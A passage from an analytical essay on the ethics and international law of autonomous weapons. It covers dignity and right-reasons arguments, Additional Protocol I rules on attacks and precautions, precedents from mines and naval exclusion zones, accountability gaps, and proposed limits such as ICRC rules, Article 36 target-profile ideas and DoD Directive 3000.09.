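Human Rights Watch defends the second premise by arguing that machines are not living beings, and adds that algorithms reduce the people they target to data points. Campaigners also have a tactical reason to favor this argument. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends putting dignity ahead of distinction in the case for a ban, because better technology is less likely to undermine an argument based on dignity.

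The usual reply is that an artillery shell does not understand what a life is either. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reply in a similar way to Sparrow's later article, *Robots and respect*, which argues that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants in a way that accepted weapons do not. Their response, also called *Robots and respect*, calls that contrast illusory.

A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner understands, even if the shell does not. This is a good answer when the gunner can see the target. But artillery crews also shell a map square at night because they believe enemy troops are somewhere in it, and they know nothing about the individuals they kill. A commander who sends a munition to search the same square for soldiers knows about as much. Anyone who condemns the munition for this reason has to condemn the shelling too, or explain why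 a person's general decision is good enough for the shelling but not for the munition.

Landmines are a worse comparison for defenders of autonomous weapons. A mine does not understand life either, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines under the Ottawa treaty of 1997. Sparrow thinks these mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed. Defenders would have to show that mines are wrong only because they cannot tell a child from a soldier, which an accurate machine could.

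Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that combatants give up their right not to be targeted only to other human beings, so a machine would wrong even a soldier who is a lawful target. This explains why the objection covers soldiers as well as civilians. But soldiers never actually make such an agreement, so the argument depends on what terms they would accept. A conscript might well prefer an enemy machine that reliably recognised surrender to an enemy soldier who did not.

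Heyns's conclusion has a similar problem. In the table above, the human troops kill about 12 more civilians than the machine does. If a rule forbids the machine out of respect for human dignity, those 12 people die for the sake of that principle, and some of them would surely object. Simpson and Müller consider whether people might accept a higher risk of death at human hands because they find death by robot especially horrible. They expect this feeling to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines. The comparison is poor because shoppers choose to use those machines and benefit from them.

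Philosophers remain divided on whether killing by machine always violates dignity. *Non-conscious on conscious violence* argues that it does not always do so, while *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* leaves open whether such weapons could meet a basic standard of respect under some conditions. It also matters whether the machine is used in policing or in war. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that Heyns was writing about law enforcement when he called unmanned force an "affront to human dignity". Police generally have to justify shooting someone by what that person is doing, whereas soldiers may usually attack enemy combatants simply because they are combatants.

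The dignity argument does not depend on area. If it is sound, an autonomous sentry gun that shoots one person at a fence wrongs that person as much as a swarm over a province wrongs each of its victims, though the swarm may have more of them. The argument hardly applies to a defence that shoots down only missiles, which have nobody inside. It is less clear whether the argument applies to weapons that target tanks. The target profile describes a vehicle, but the crew die too, so supporters of the argument have to decide whether it matters what the sensor was looking for or whom the weapon kills. In either case, the argument supports limits on targets much better than limits on area.

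*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. This effect could depend on scale. An officer who activates a weapon over a whole region every morning may stop thinking of it as killing, but so may an officer who approves hundreds of strikes a day.

### Acting for the right reasons

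Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered two objections that they intended to hold however much the technology improved. The blog essay *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains and criticises the first. That objection starts from the claim that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules. Purves and colleagues say nobody can do this. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who argued that however carefully we draw up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. If both claims are true, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

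The essay replies that programmers do not have to write all the rules, because a machine can learn from large numbers of examples. This reply is stronger now than in 2015, since language models learn this way and can follow instructions that nobody has coded. That does not show that they exercise moral judgement, but it does mean that the lack of a complete rulebook is not enough to prove that machines cannot.

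Purves and colleagues also concede that a machine might make fewer mistakes of fact and react faster. The essay compares a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a machine that has none and does so 5 per cent of the time. In 100 attacks the soldier would make 15 more wrong attacks than the machine. To explain why that might not settle the question, they turn to their second objection:

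1. Those who decide to kill in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons at all.
3. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill, even if it always picks the right target.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with examples of bad soldiers. One enlists because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members, but in the war he attacks only lawful targets. Another is a sociopath who follows the rules without caring about anyone. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and more uneasy about a government that recruited whole armies of them. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

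*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that this objection favours soldiers only if we imagine ideal ones. Real armies contain some soldiers who act out of hatred or revenge. A machine cannot act for good or bad reasons, so it may be preferable to troops who are only likely to act well. James Simpson, in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), also rejects the objection as unsound. He is not the Simpson who wrote with Müller.

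*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* criticizes both this argument and Sparrow's for resting on an incoherent assumption. Both treat a weapon as independent enough to make the decision but not independent enough to have reasons or bear blame, and those claims are certainly in tension. If the weapon is only a tool, we should ask about the reasons of the people who launched it, as we do with a cruise missile. Purves and colleagues can point out that their sociopath makes decisions without responding to moral reasons, so there may be something between a tool and a full moral agent. But a munition that dives when a radar signal matches its profile is much more like the missile than the sociopath.

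Purves and colleagues say that their objection always counts against these weapons but that other considerations, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh it. So even if their argument succeeds, it does not show that the weapons should be banned. This puts their view closer to Arkin's than to Heyns's.

If the reasons that matter are the commander's, a larger area does make a difference. Suppose an officer sends munitions against twelve armoured vehicles advancing on a town. The officer's reason, to protect the town, applies to all twelve. If the officer instead activates a weapon against armoured vehicles anywhere in the province, the weapon may find one in a repair yard 80 kilometres from the fighting. That vehicle is still a military objective and the attack may be lawful, but destroying it does little to protect the town, and the attack may kill the mechanics working on it even though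 the officer's reason did not apply to them.

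## Does the law of war allow it?

No treaty in force regulates autonomous weapons as a class, although several regulate mines, which are similar but simpler. Whether a commander may activate an autonomous weapon over a large area therefore depends on the general duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which people have to apply to each attack. Lawyers disagree about whether ten strikes by one weapon across a province in six hours are one attack or ten, and about when a person should judge whether they are lawful.

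Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Iran have not. They are still bound by customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding, and the ICRC counts the Protocol's main rules on attacks as custom. But the United States has disputed parts of the ICRC's list, so arguments from the Protocol's exact wording carry less weight with it than with a state that has joined, such as Russia.

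### How much can count as one attack?

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition doesn't limit an attack's area, duration or number of shots.

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes several rival readings of what counts as an attack. Some lawyers think an attack begins when the weapon releases force against a target it has selected. Others compare activating the weapon to laying a mine, and think the attack begins at activation. On the narrowest reading, every firing is a separate attack. One scholar Sari cites thinks this reading would in effect rule out autonomous weapons, presumably because no person makes a judgement at the moment of firing.

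The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, takes a middle course. It counts each time the weapon selects and engages something as a separate attack, but treats every attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. This is a little artificial, since an attack on a tank could begin hours before anyone knew the tank was there. However, it keeps the legal judgement with a person and stops commanders from treating unrelated strikes as a single attack.

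Counting several strikes as one attack can hide a strike that would be hard to justify on its own. Suppose a weapon strikes ten times. Nine strikes destroy radars in open country and hurt no civilians. The tenth destroys a supply lorry in a village and kills eight civilians. If all ten strikes are one attack, the commander can weigh the eight deaths against nine radars and a lorry, and the harm may not look excessive. If the tenth strike is a separate attack, the commander has to weigh the deaths against the lorry alone, which is very hard to justify.

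Ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, have declared that military advantage should be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The Pentagon's law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC replies that an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that its parts must be connected. If loitering munitions destroy radars as part of a raid on an enemy's air defence system, the military advantage of each strike can include its contribution to the raid. Strikes with no such connection must be justified individually.

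This test limits how long an attack can last more than how far it can extend. A one-night raid on air defences along 300 kilometres of front may have a single purpose. A weapon that patrols for a month and attacks whatever targets it finds has no single purpose, so its operator could not use the value of one week's targets to justify civilian deaths in another week.

### Effects that nobody can limit

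Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, of which it describes three kinds:

- attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective
- attacks with a weapon or method that people cannot direct at one
- attacks with a weapon or method whose effects people cannot limit as the law requires

The British group Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on legal reviews of new weapons, was one of the first to argue on this basis for limits on area and duration. As Sari reports, Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued in 2016 that the Protocol's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" refers to people, who must apply their legal judgement to a specific objective at a specific time. The larger the area and the longer the operation, the more targets a single judgement has to cover. Eventually the commander is approving a policy for the whole region rather than judging any particular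 attack.

The ICRC reaches a similar conclusion in four steps:

1. People must decide whether an attack is lawful, and they cannot delegate that decision to a machine.
2. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without them once it is active, so they have to decide before they activate it.
3. At that point they do not know what the weapon will strike, where or when. They therefore have to consider every possible strike, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active, including foreseeable changes.
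4. They can do this only if they tightly limit the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the types of target.

The ICRC says that using a weapon is like firing blind if the commander cannot understand, predict and explain its effects. The commander must know how the sensors work and how darkness, weather or enemy deception would affect them, just as someone who fires a laser-guided bomb needs to know how smoke affects a laser. The ICRC thinks some weapons would fail this test wherever they were used. If a weapon's software keeps learning after activation, or a swarm behaves in ways that nobody designed, the commander may know only the probabilities of different effects. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

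Using an AI system to control weapons over a large area can also break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that a swarm that targets soldiers but cannot recognise surrender or serious wounds would probably strike many people who were no longer taking part in the fighting.

A literal duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful would be impossible to meet, because no gunner can promise that every shell will land on a military target. The ICRC limits the duty to changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", which makes it much easier to defend. For example, the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes.

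Under this test, the result for the earlier illustrative weapon depends on area. If its lookalikes are civilian lorries, a commander who activates it over 10,000 square kilometres should expect ten attacks on them, which plainly fails the test. Over 100 square kilometres, the chance of at least one such attack is 9.5 per cent, and lawyers could argue either way. No treaty specifies a tolerable percentage. Article 36, in *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, welcomed the ICRC's view that states need new rules, partly to clarify how the existing ones apply. It would therefore be hard to claim that present law contains a precise limit on area.

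Many lawyers reject the first of the ICRC's steps. They think the law requires people to meet certain standards but lets them choose how. Sari quotes William Boothby, who calls the Protocol's article on precautions "agnostic" about whether a person or something else performs them. Marco Sassòli, another lawyer Sari cites, accepts that planners may do their work long before an attack and far from it. But he says they must define the parameters the robot follows and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them.

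The drafting history gives this view some support. When states negotiated the Protocol, the ICRC explained that it had proposed flexible wording on precautions so that each state could adapt it to the way its forces were organised. But the law does not regulate only results. The same conference rejected an absolute duty to ensure that targets were military and instead required attackers to do everything feasible to check. An officer's compliance with that duty therefore depends on making every feasible check, regardless of whether the weapon hits a tank or a bus. A state that wants to leave the checking to a machine has to show that the machine checks well enough, and a good record over one road is weak evidence that it will do so across a whole province.

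### Separate targets in one town

Article 51(5)(a) addresses area bombing of the kind that destroyed cities in the Second World War. It prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. If a town contains a barracks in the north and a depot in the south, an air force may not bomb everything in between.

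A loitering munition that searches the town for tanks does not physically do this, because it dives on one vehicle and leaves the next street standing. Its defenders can fairly argue that it complies with the paragraph better than a bomber does. They can also argue that more precise weapons make the rule stricter, since an army can now hit objectives separately that it once had to bomb together.

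The difficulty arises when a commander draws a box around the town and makes one estimate of civilian harm for everything inside it, which treats the tank beside the school and the tank in the quarry as the same target. It is doubtful that this breaks Article 51(5)(a), because the paragraph covers bombardment, not how an officer estimates harm. It would probably break the proportionality rule, since an average for the town hides the harm expected at the school. The commander could avoid the problem by drawing several small boxes that leave out the streets around the school and judging each box separately.

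An international tribunal has rejected a similar argument. Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, defended attacks by arguing that they took place in military zones. According to Sari, the appeal judges held that attackers must distinguish between civilian and military targets case by case. An army therefore can't make everything in a district a lawful target by declaring the district military.

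### Checking the target and calling off the attack

Article 57 sets out the duty of precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

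"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military as well as humanitarian needs into account. The British military manual, as Sari quotes it, applies these duties to everyone from commanders-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative".

States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway requires the target to be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The illustrative weapon would fail even Norway's test, whatever the size of the area, because more than half of its attacks are on lookalikes. With ten times as many real targets, it would pass Norway's test but perhaps not the French or Spanish one. Whether the weapon is legal can therefore depend on how many enemy vehicles are in the area. Sari himself thinks the certainty required should vary with the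 military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

His main argument is that the duty to verify a target continues after launch when a weapon is looking for any member of a class. He divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. Nobody can complete the last task when such a weapon is activated, because there is no specific object yet.

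Sari compares two weapons to show how much a machine might take over. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets. The weapon looks for the radar signal that defines the target, and the attack ends if the signal stops before impact. His other example is a hypothetical weapon based on Rafael's SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with software that learns what a type of target looks like. It would search an area for both air defences and self-propelled guns, classify each object from learned visual features that stand in for the legally relevant facts, and then rank the objects it found. Sari thinks that if it also adjusted its own target profiles, it would come close to making the legal decision itself.

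Sari concludes that the ICRC's position would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, since only people could make the legal assessments and nobody can finish them before launch. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe that all such weapons are unlawful, so he would drop the claim that people can never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

The ICRC has a partial answer to Sari's objection. If the only things in an area that could match the target profile are enemy radars far from any civilians, the commander already knows enough about every possible target, and identifying the particular one that will be struck adds little. The ICRC also writes that instructions given beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own, and that attackers must keep collecting information during the attack where feasible. But its answer works only for tightly controlled areas, so the objection is strongest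 where the area is large.

His own position is stricter than it may first appear. He argues that nobody can assess proportionality until the weapon has found a specific target. The weapon then has to send its information to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off if it detects anything civilian nearby. He accepts that current AI cannot make the assessment and that breaking off would make the weapon much less useful. He also writes that if people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, they must do so, other things being equal. He would let a machine do all the verifying only if it met the required level of certainty, human involvement would be too great a military disadvantage, and the benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. A cheap munition that can recognise a tank but not the civilians beside it would not meet those conditions in a populated district.

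The duty to cancel is a separate problem, because nothing can "become apparent" to a commander who has no view of the target. Armies have long used missiles that nobody can recall, so the law cannot require every weapon to be recallable. But those missiles usually reach their targets within minutes, whereas a refugee column has plenty of time to arrive while a munition loiters for nine hours. The ICRC therefore wants people to be able to monitor and deactivate autonomous weapons, or else wants the weapons to destroy or disable themselves, with a backup in case that fails. It adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse a commander from taking precautions that were feasible with another weapon. If a supervised drone could do the same job, the commander may be legally obliged to use it.

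### Minefields on land

Armies have held ground for more than a century with mines, which explode without anyone choosing the target. The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari disagrees, because a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it, while a Harpy searches and compares. But both can kill someone hours after the last person involved has left, so the law on mines is a useful precedent either way.

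States first restricted landmines under the CCW in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996 with Amended Protocol II. The protocol requires measures such as fencing and monitoring to keep civilians out of certain minefields. Under it, the ban on treating separate military objectives in a town as one also covers mines. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey have accepted the protocol, although they are not parties to Additional Protocol I.

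It also sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or guns. No more than one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

Most states decided that even this was not enough and joined the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines but leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions similarly exempts a munition that contains fewer than ten submunitions, if each is designed to detect and attack a single target object and meets other conditions, such as electronic self-destruction. The American CBU-105, which releases 40 sensor-guided warheads, exceeds that limit, but the United States has not joined the convention. Both treaties treat weapons that seek out objects more leniently than weapons that people set off.

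These precedents show that the law can allow unattended weapons over an area. But a minefield stays where the army put it, so soldiers can fence it, map it and tell civilians where it is. A loitering munition may move to the next valley within ten minutes, and soldiers cannot fence its search area while the front is moving. However, it may be far better than a mine at telling a tank from a tractor, and it runs out of fuel in hours, while old mines can kill for decades. The comparison supports using such weapons in small, closed areas for short periods, but offers little support for letting them roam across inhabited land.

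### Mines and exclusion zones at sea

The Eighth Hague Convention of 1907 already dealt with naval weapons that had escaped their users' control. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it, and an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A similar rule for a munition that loses its data link would be easy to write, but an hour would be too long. A drifting mine may travel a few kilometres in that time, while an aircraft could fly 100 kilometres.

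The San Remo Manual of 1994 is an influential restatement of the law of naval warfare, written by experts, but it is not a treaty. It allows belligerents to use mines to deny an area of sea to the enemy, but on the high seas they must respect neutral shipping, for instance by providing safe alternative routes. Wherever they lay mines, they must notify shipping when they arm them, unless the mines can detonate only against military vessels. More selective weapons therefore need fewer warnings, which helps the case for an undersea weapon that responds only to the sound of enemy submarines.

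Naval exclusion zones cover much larger areas. In 1982 Britain declared a total exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands, covering roughly 430,000 square kilometres. It announced that it would regard any ship or aircraft, military or civilian, that was there without permission as hostile. This could be read as legal permission to fire at whatever enters a region.

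The San Remo Manual rejects that idea. A belligerent that declares a zone keeps all its legal duties, and the same law applies inside and outside the zone. The zone's size, location and duration must not exceed what military necessity and proportionality strictly require. The belligerent must declare the zone publicly and provide safe passage for neutral ships where necessary. A fishing boat that strays into the zone keeps its civilian status. An enemy warship is a military objective whether it is inside or outside the zone, as the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* was when a British submarine sank it outside Britain's declared zone.

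A zone can still make an autonomous weapon safer, because most civilian crews will stay away. In the earlier formula, it reduces the number of lookalikes in the area but does not change what counts as a target. Zones are therefore a good precedent for a weapon that hunts warships in waters where the navy has given notice and checked that civilian shipping has left, but a poor one for a weapon that attacks every vessel it finds.

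The comparison is even weaker on land. A ship's master can hear a radio warning and steer around the zone, but people in a city may be ill, trapped or afraid to leave their homes. Civilians who ignore a warning keep their legal protection. An army that announced a "free fire" district and attacked anyone who moved there would break the law, however clearly it had marked the boundary. Military kill boxes, which allow pilots or gunners to attack within a marked area, do not remove the attacker's duties to civilians either.

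### Who answers for a strike nobody foresaw?

Nobody can prosecute a weapon, so only the state and the people involved can be held responsible. A draft discussed by states in Geneva in June 2026, which Sari quotes, affirmed that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and must pay compensation where appropriate if they break the rules. It remains responsible even if no individual officer was to blame. But if its forces took every feasible precaution and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have expected, they may not have broken any rule, and the victims may have no legal claim. A state can still choose to pay, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims of Flight 655 without accepting legal liability.

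Convicting an individual is harder, because prosecutors have to prove what that person intended or knew. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which is easier to prove, for attacks on civilians. Neither court treated ordinary carelessness as enough for that crime.

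| What the officer knew | Did the state break IHL? | Could the officer be convicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests in similar conditions gave no hint of the failure | Probably not | No |
| Nobody had tested the weapon in that terrain | Probably, if testing was feasible | Unlikely under the Rome Statute; possible if recklessness is enough |
| Tests showed it would almost certainly strike civilians | Yes | Possibly, but lawyers would dispute which crime it was |
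| The weapon would strike civilians, and the officer wanted it to | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, the officer could say that the weapon was meant only for tanks and that hitting civilian lorries was a mistake. Prosecutors could reply that an officer who launches the weapon expecting ten such mistakes has knowingly accepted them. This argument is easier to make when the area is large. The illustrative weapon is almost certain to attack at least one lookalike over 10,000 square kilometres, and an officer who has seen the test results can hardly deny knowing that. If the area were only 100 square kilometres, the officer could say that a mistake was unlikely.

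Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty if they should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop them. This rule does not fill the gap, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The rule could apply only to a senior officer whose subordinates committed a crime by launching the weapon.

The knowledge requirement also creates a bad incentive. If an army never measures how often its weapon attacks civilian vehicles, its officers are harder to convict. The state would find it harder to claim that it had taken every feasible precaution, but no officer would go to prison for that failure.

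## Is it enough to limit the machine's role?

The law of war sets no maximum area and no tolerable error rate, so many proposals would instead restrict what the machine may do. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, sort the possible controls into three types:

- limits on the weapon, such as what it may attack, for how long and over what area, and whether it has a fail-safe
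- limits on the surroundings, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians
- supervision by a person who can step in

Limits on the weapon are attractive because people can set them before the fighting starts, and because they do not depend on an alert officer or a working radio link. But Boulanin and colleagues concluded that states need a combination of all three types of control, since a weapon restricted to attacking tanks can still attack one parked beside civilians waiting for a bus.

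### Only objects, never people

In August 2026 the ICRC asked governments to add two rules to the text they were about to finish in Geneva. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", as well as any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way.

Much of this wording comes from the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine, but the ICRC's version is broader. It covers how an army uses a weapon as well as its design, so it would bar a commander from making an anti-vehicle gun sensitive enough to fire at people on foot. The clause on target profiles would probably also cover a munition that homes in on soldiers' mobile phones, because although a phone is an object, the munition uses it to target the person carrying it.

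The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It worries about wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects the weapons to spread to policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

Under the ban, no sensor would have to distinguish a fighter from a civilian, or a soldier who is surrendering from one who is reloading. Critics can object that the ban would apply even where civilians are very unlikely to be, such as between two fences on a closed border. But soldiers have crossed the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas to defect, and a gun that fired at every human shape there would kill them too. Arkin's long-run argument is a stronger objection. If machines ever recognised surrender more reliably than soldiers do, a permanent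 ban could lead to more deaths, and states would have a reason to reconsider it.

A crewed tank is a harder case. The ICRC's wording would allow an autonomous munition to attack it, because the target profile describes a vehicle and the vehicle triggers the attack. The attack would still probably kill three or four people. One defence of the rule is that a tank is easier for a sensor to identify and its crew are normally combatants. But if the crew stop, open the hatches and raise their hands, the tank still matches the profile. The ban therefore makes attacks on surrendering soldiers less likely but does not rule them out.

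### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC's other proposed rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. Drafts from May and December 2025 included this restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

The ICRC's example of the bus that briefly carries soldiers shows which error the rule would prevent. Suppose the soldiers ride in the bus from eight until ten in the morning. At nine, an officer activates a munition that may attack buses of that model for the next six hours. It finds the bus at two in the afternoon, when the passengers are civilians. The officer was right about the bus at nine, and the software identified it correctly, but the munition still attacks a civilian object. The risk of this error grows the longer a weapon stays active. It doesn't arise with tanks, because they don't return to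 civilian use.

The ICRC claims only that the risk is significantly lower for objects of this kind. The software can still mistake a tractor for a tank, and a real tank may be next to a school. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a profile based on shape alone would match friendly vehicles as well as enemy ones. It could also match the old tanks that many towns in eastern Europe display as war memorials.

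Under this restriction, an army could not use autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. A civilian lorry that is carrying shells to the front is a lawful target because of its use, but soldiers would have to attack it with a weapon that they aim themselves. An enemy that knew this might move more of its ammunition in civilian lorries, which would put other drivers in danger.

An army lorry is a harder case still, because it is arguably military by nature but may look much like a commercial lorry built on the same chassis. A commander could claim to be obeying the rule by using the weapon only against army lorries, even though its sensor accepted both kinds as targets.

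### Everything that matches the profile

In a 2019 Article 36 discussion paper on target profiles, Richard Moyes offers a way to deal with this problem. He separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when" from weapons that apply force to a "what". A gunner chooses where and when a shell will land, while the user of an autonomous weapon relies on a target profile.

Moyes compares the things a weapon is meant to hit with everything that fits its target profile. A typical anti-personnel mine is meant for soldiers, but it explodes under any weight above about 10 kilograms, including a small child's. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kilograms, which rules out far more things, but not a tractor or a school bus.

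He also considers a weapon that detects engine heat. A commander wants to use it against enemy armour in an area where civilians are driving too. Every car with a warm engine fits the profile. If the weapon hits a civilian's car, it has worked as designed, so testing whether it reliably hits what it detects would not reveal the danger.

Like a stricter threshold, a narrower profile spares more civilian objects but misses more tanks. A commander who uses a cruder profile has to control the surroundings more tightly, so the same munition may be acceptable on a closed battlefield but not on a motorway.

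Article 36 proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, that can change their own profiles, or whose profiles cannot be effectively understood. Users of any other autonomous weapon would have to understand it and control where and for how long it operates.

This approach would make the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature much harder to evade. Regulators would check what else in the area matches the target profile, regardless of what the commander meant to attack. If commercial lorries also match it, the weapon is not restricted to military lorries.

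Nobody can list everything a modern image classifier will accept. An engineer can explain in one sentence a spring that gives way at 10 kilograms, but a neural network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks may respond to features its makers never noticed. A strict ban on profiles that people cannot understand might therefore rule out many weapons that use cameras, while a ban that demanded less understanding would allow them based on test results.

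### A stated area, time and number of shots

Limits on area and time have the widest support, and United States policy already includes a version of them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and geographic area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. A munition that reaches the edge of its search area while following a tank must therefore break off or ask an operator.

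This requirement addresses weapons that leave their intended area or stay active for too long, as old mines do. But it sets no limit on how large the area or how long the period can be. If a commander intends a weapon to hunt targets across a province for a month, the weapon meets the requirement as long as it stays in the province and stops on time. The requirement also doesn't limit how many mistakes the weapon can make inside that area.

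The directive also does not cap the number of shots, although it mentions other operational constraints, which could include a cap. A cap would limit the damage from errors. If the illustrative weapon described earlier could make only five attacks over 10,000 square kilometres, it would hit between two and three wrong objects on average instead of ten, but more than half of its attacks would still hit the wrong object.

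The directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that need no further input after activation, so the standard does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often think it does. The directive also aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which it does not define.

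### Who has to approve the weapon

The main safeguard in the Department of Defense directive is a review by senior officials. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

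At the development stage, these officials check that the weapon is designed to stay within the intended area and time, and that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they check that operators understand the weapon's limits, that programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, and that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

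| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that homes in on a tank chosen by an operator | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that stops missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | Local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | Defence of an uncrewed craft against objects |
| Munition that searches a valley for any tank | Yes | It chooses its target from a class |
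| Supervised sentry gun that selects people by itself | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Landmine | No | The directive does not apply to mines |

The directive does not prohibit weapons that select people, but it requires senior officials to review them. Outsiders have seen little of how strict those officials are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required yearly reports on approvals and notice of any waiver.

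The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the process without adding major new limits. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to issue it within 90 days, by 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September.

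Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the danger of a hurried rewrite of the Pentagon's directive, and asked how the Pentagon would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill that would write the existing review into law. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The difference matters because the Pentagon can loosen its own directive without Congress, but not a statute.

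### Only defence

Limiting a machine to defence works best against missiles, since almost nothing else moves like one. The American directive exempts defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them, they attack only objects, and they protect crewed platforms or occupied installations from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

The exemption is broader than the phrase "local defense" suggests. The Department of Defense does not define a maximum distance, and the weapon need not be at the installation it protects if a network connects them. A separate exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels does not mention local defense or the speed of the attack. A navy could send an uncrewed boat deep into enemy waters and let it fire, under supervision, at craft that threatened it. The boat would be defending itself, but only because the navy had sent it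 where the enemy was sure to attack.

Limiting a system to defence also does not prevent the error that matters most in the air, which is attacking friendly aircraft. The Patriot missile system was defending itself or its surroundings when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. A rule that allows attacks only on objects would not have protected their crews, because an aircraft is an object.

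The risk is greater when the defended place is a city. A battery in the centre whose interceptors have a range of 20 kilometres can fire anywhere over about 1,250 square kilometres of homes, roads and flight paths, even if it is restricted to drones and missiles and its crew can override it. Some attack drones fly at about the speed of a small private plane, so speed alone is not enough to tell them apart. Even when the battery correctly shoots down a drone, the wreckage may land on somebody's house.

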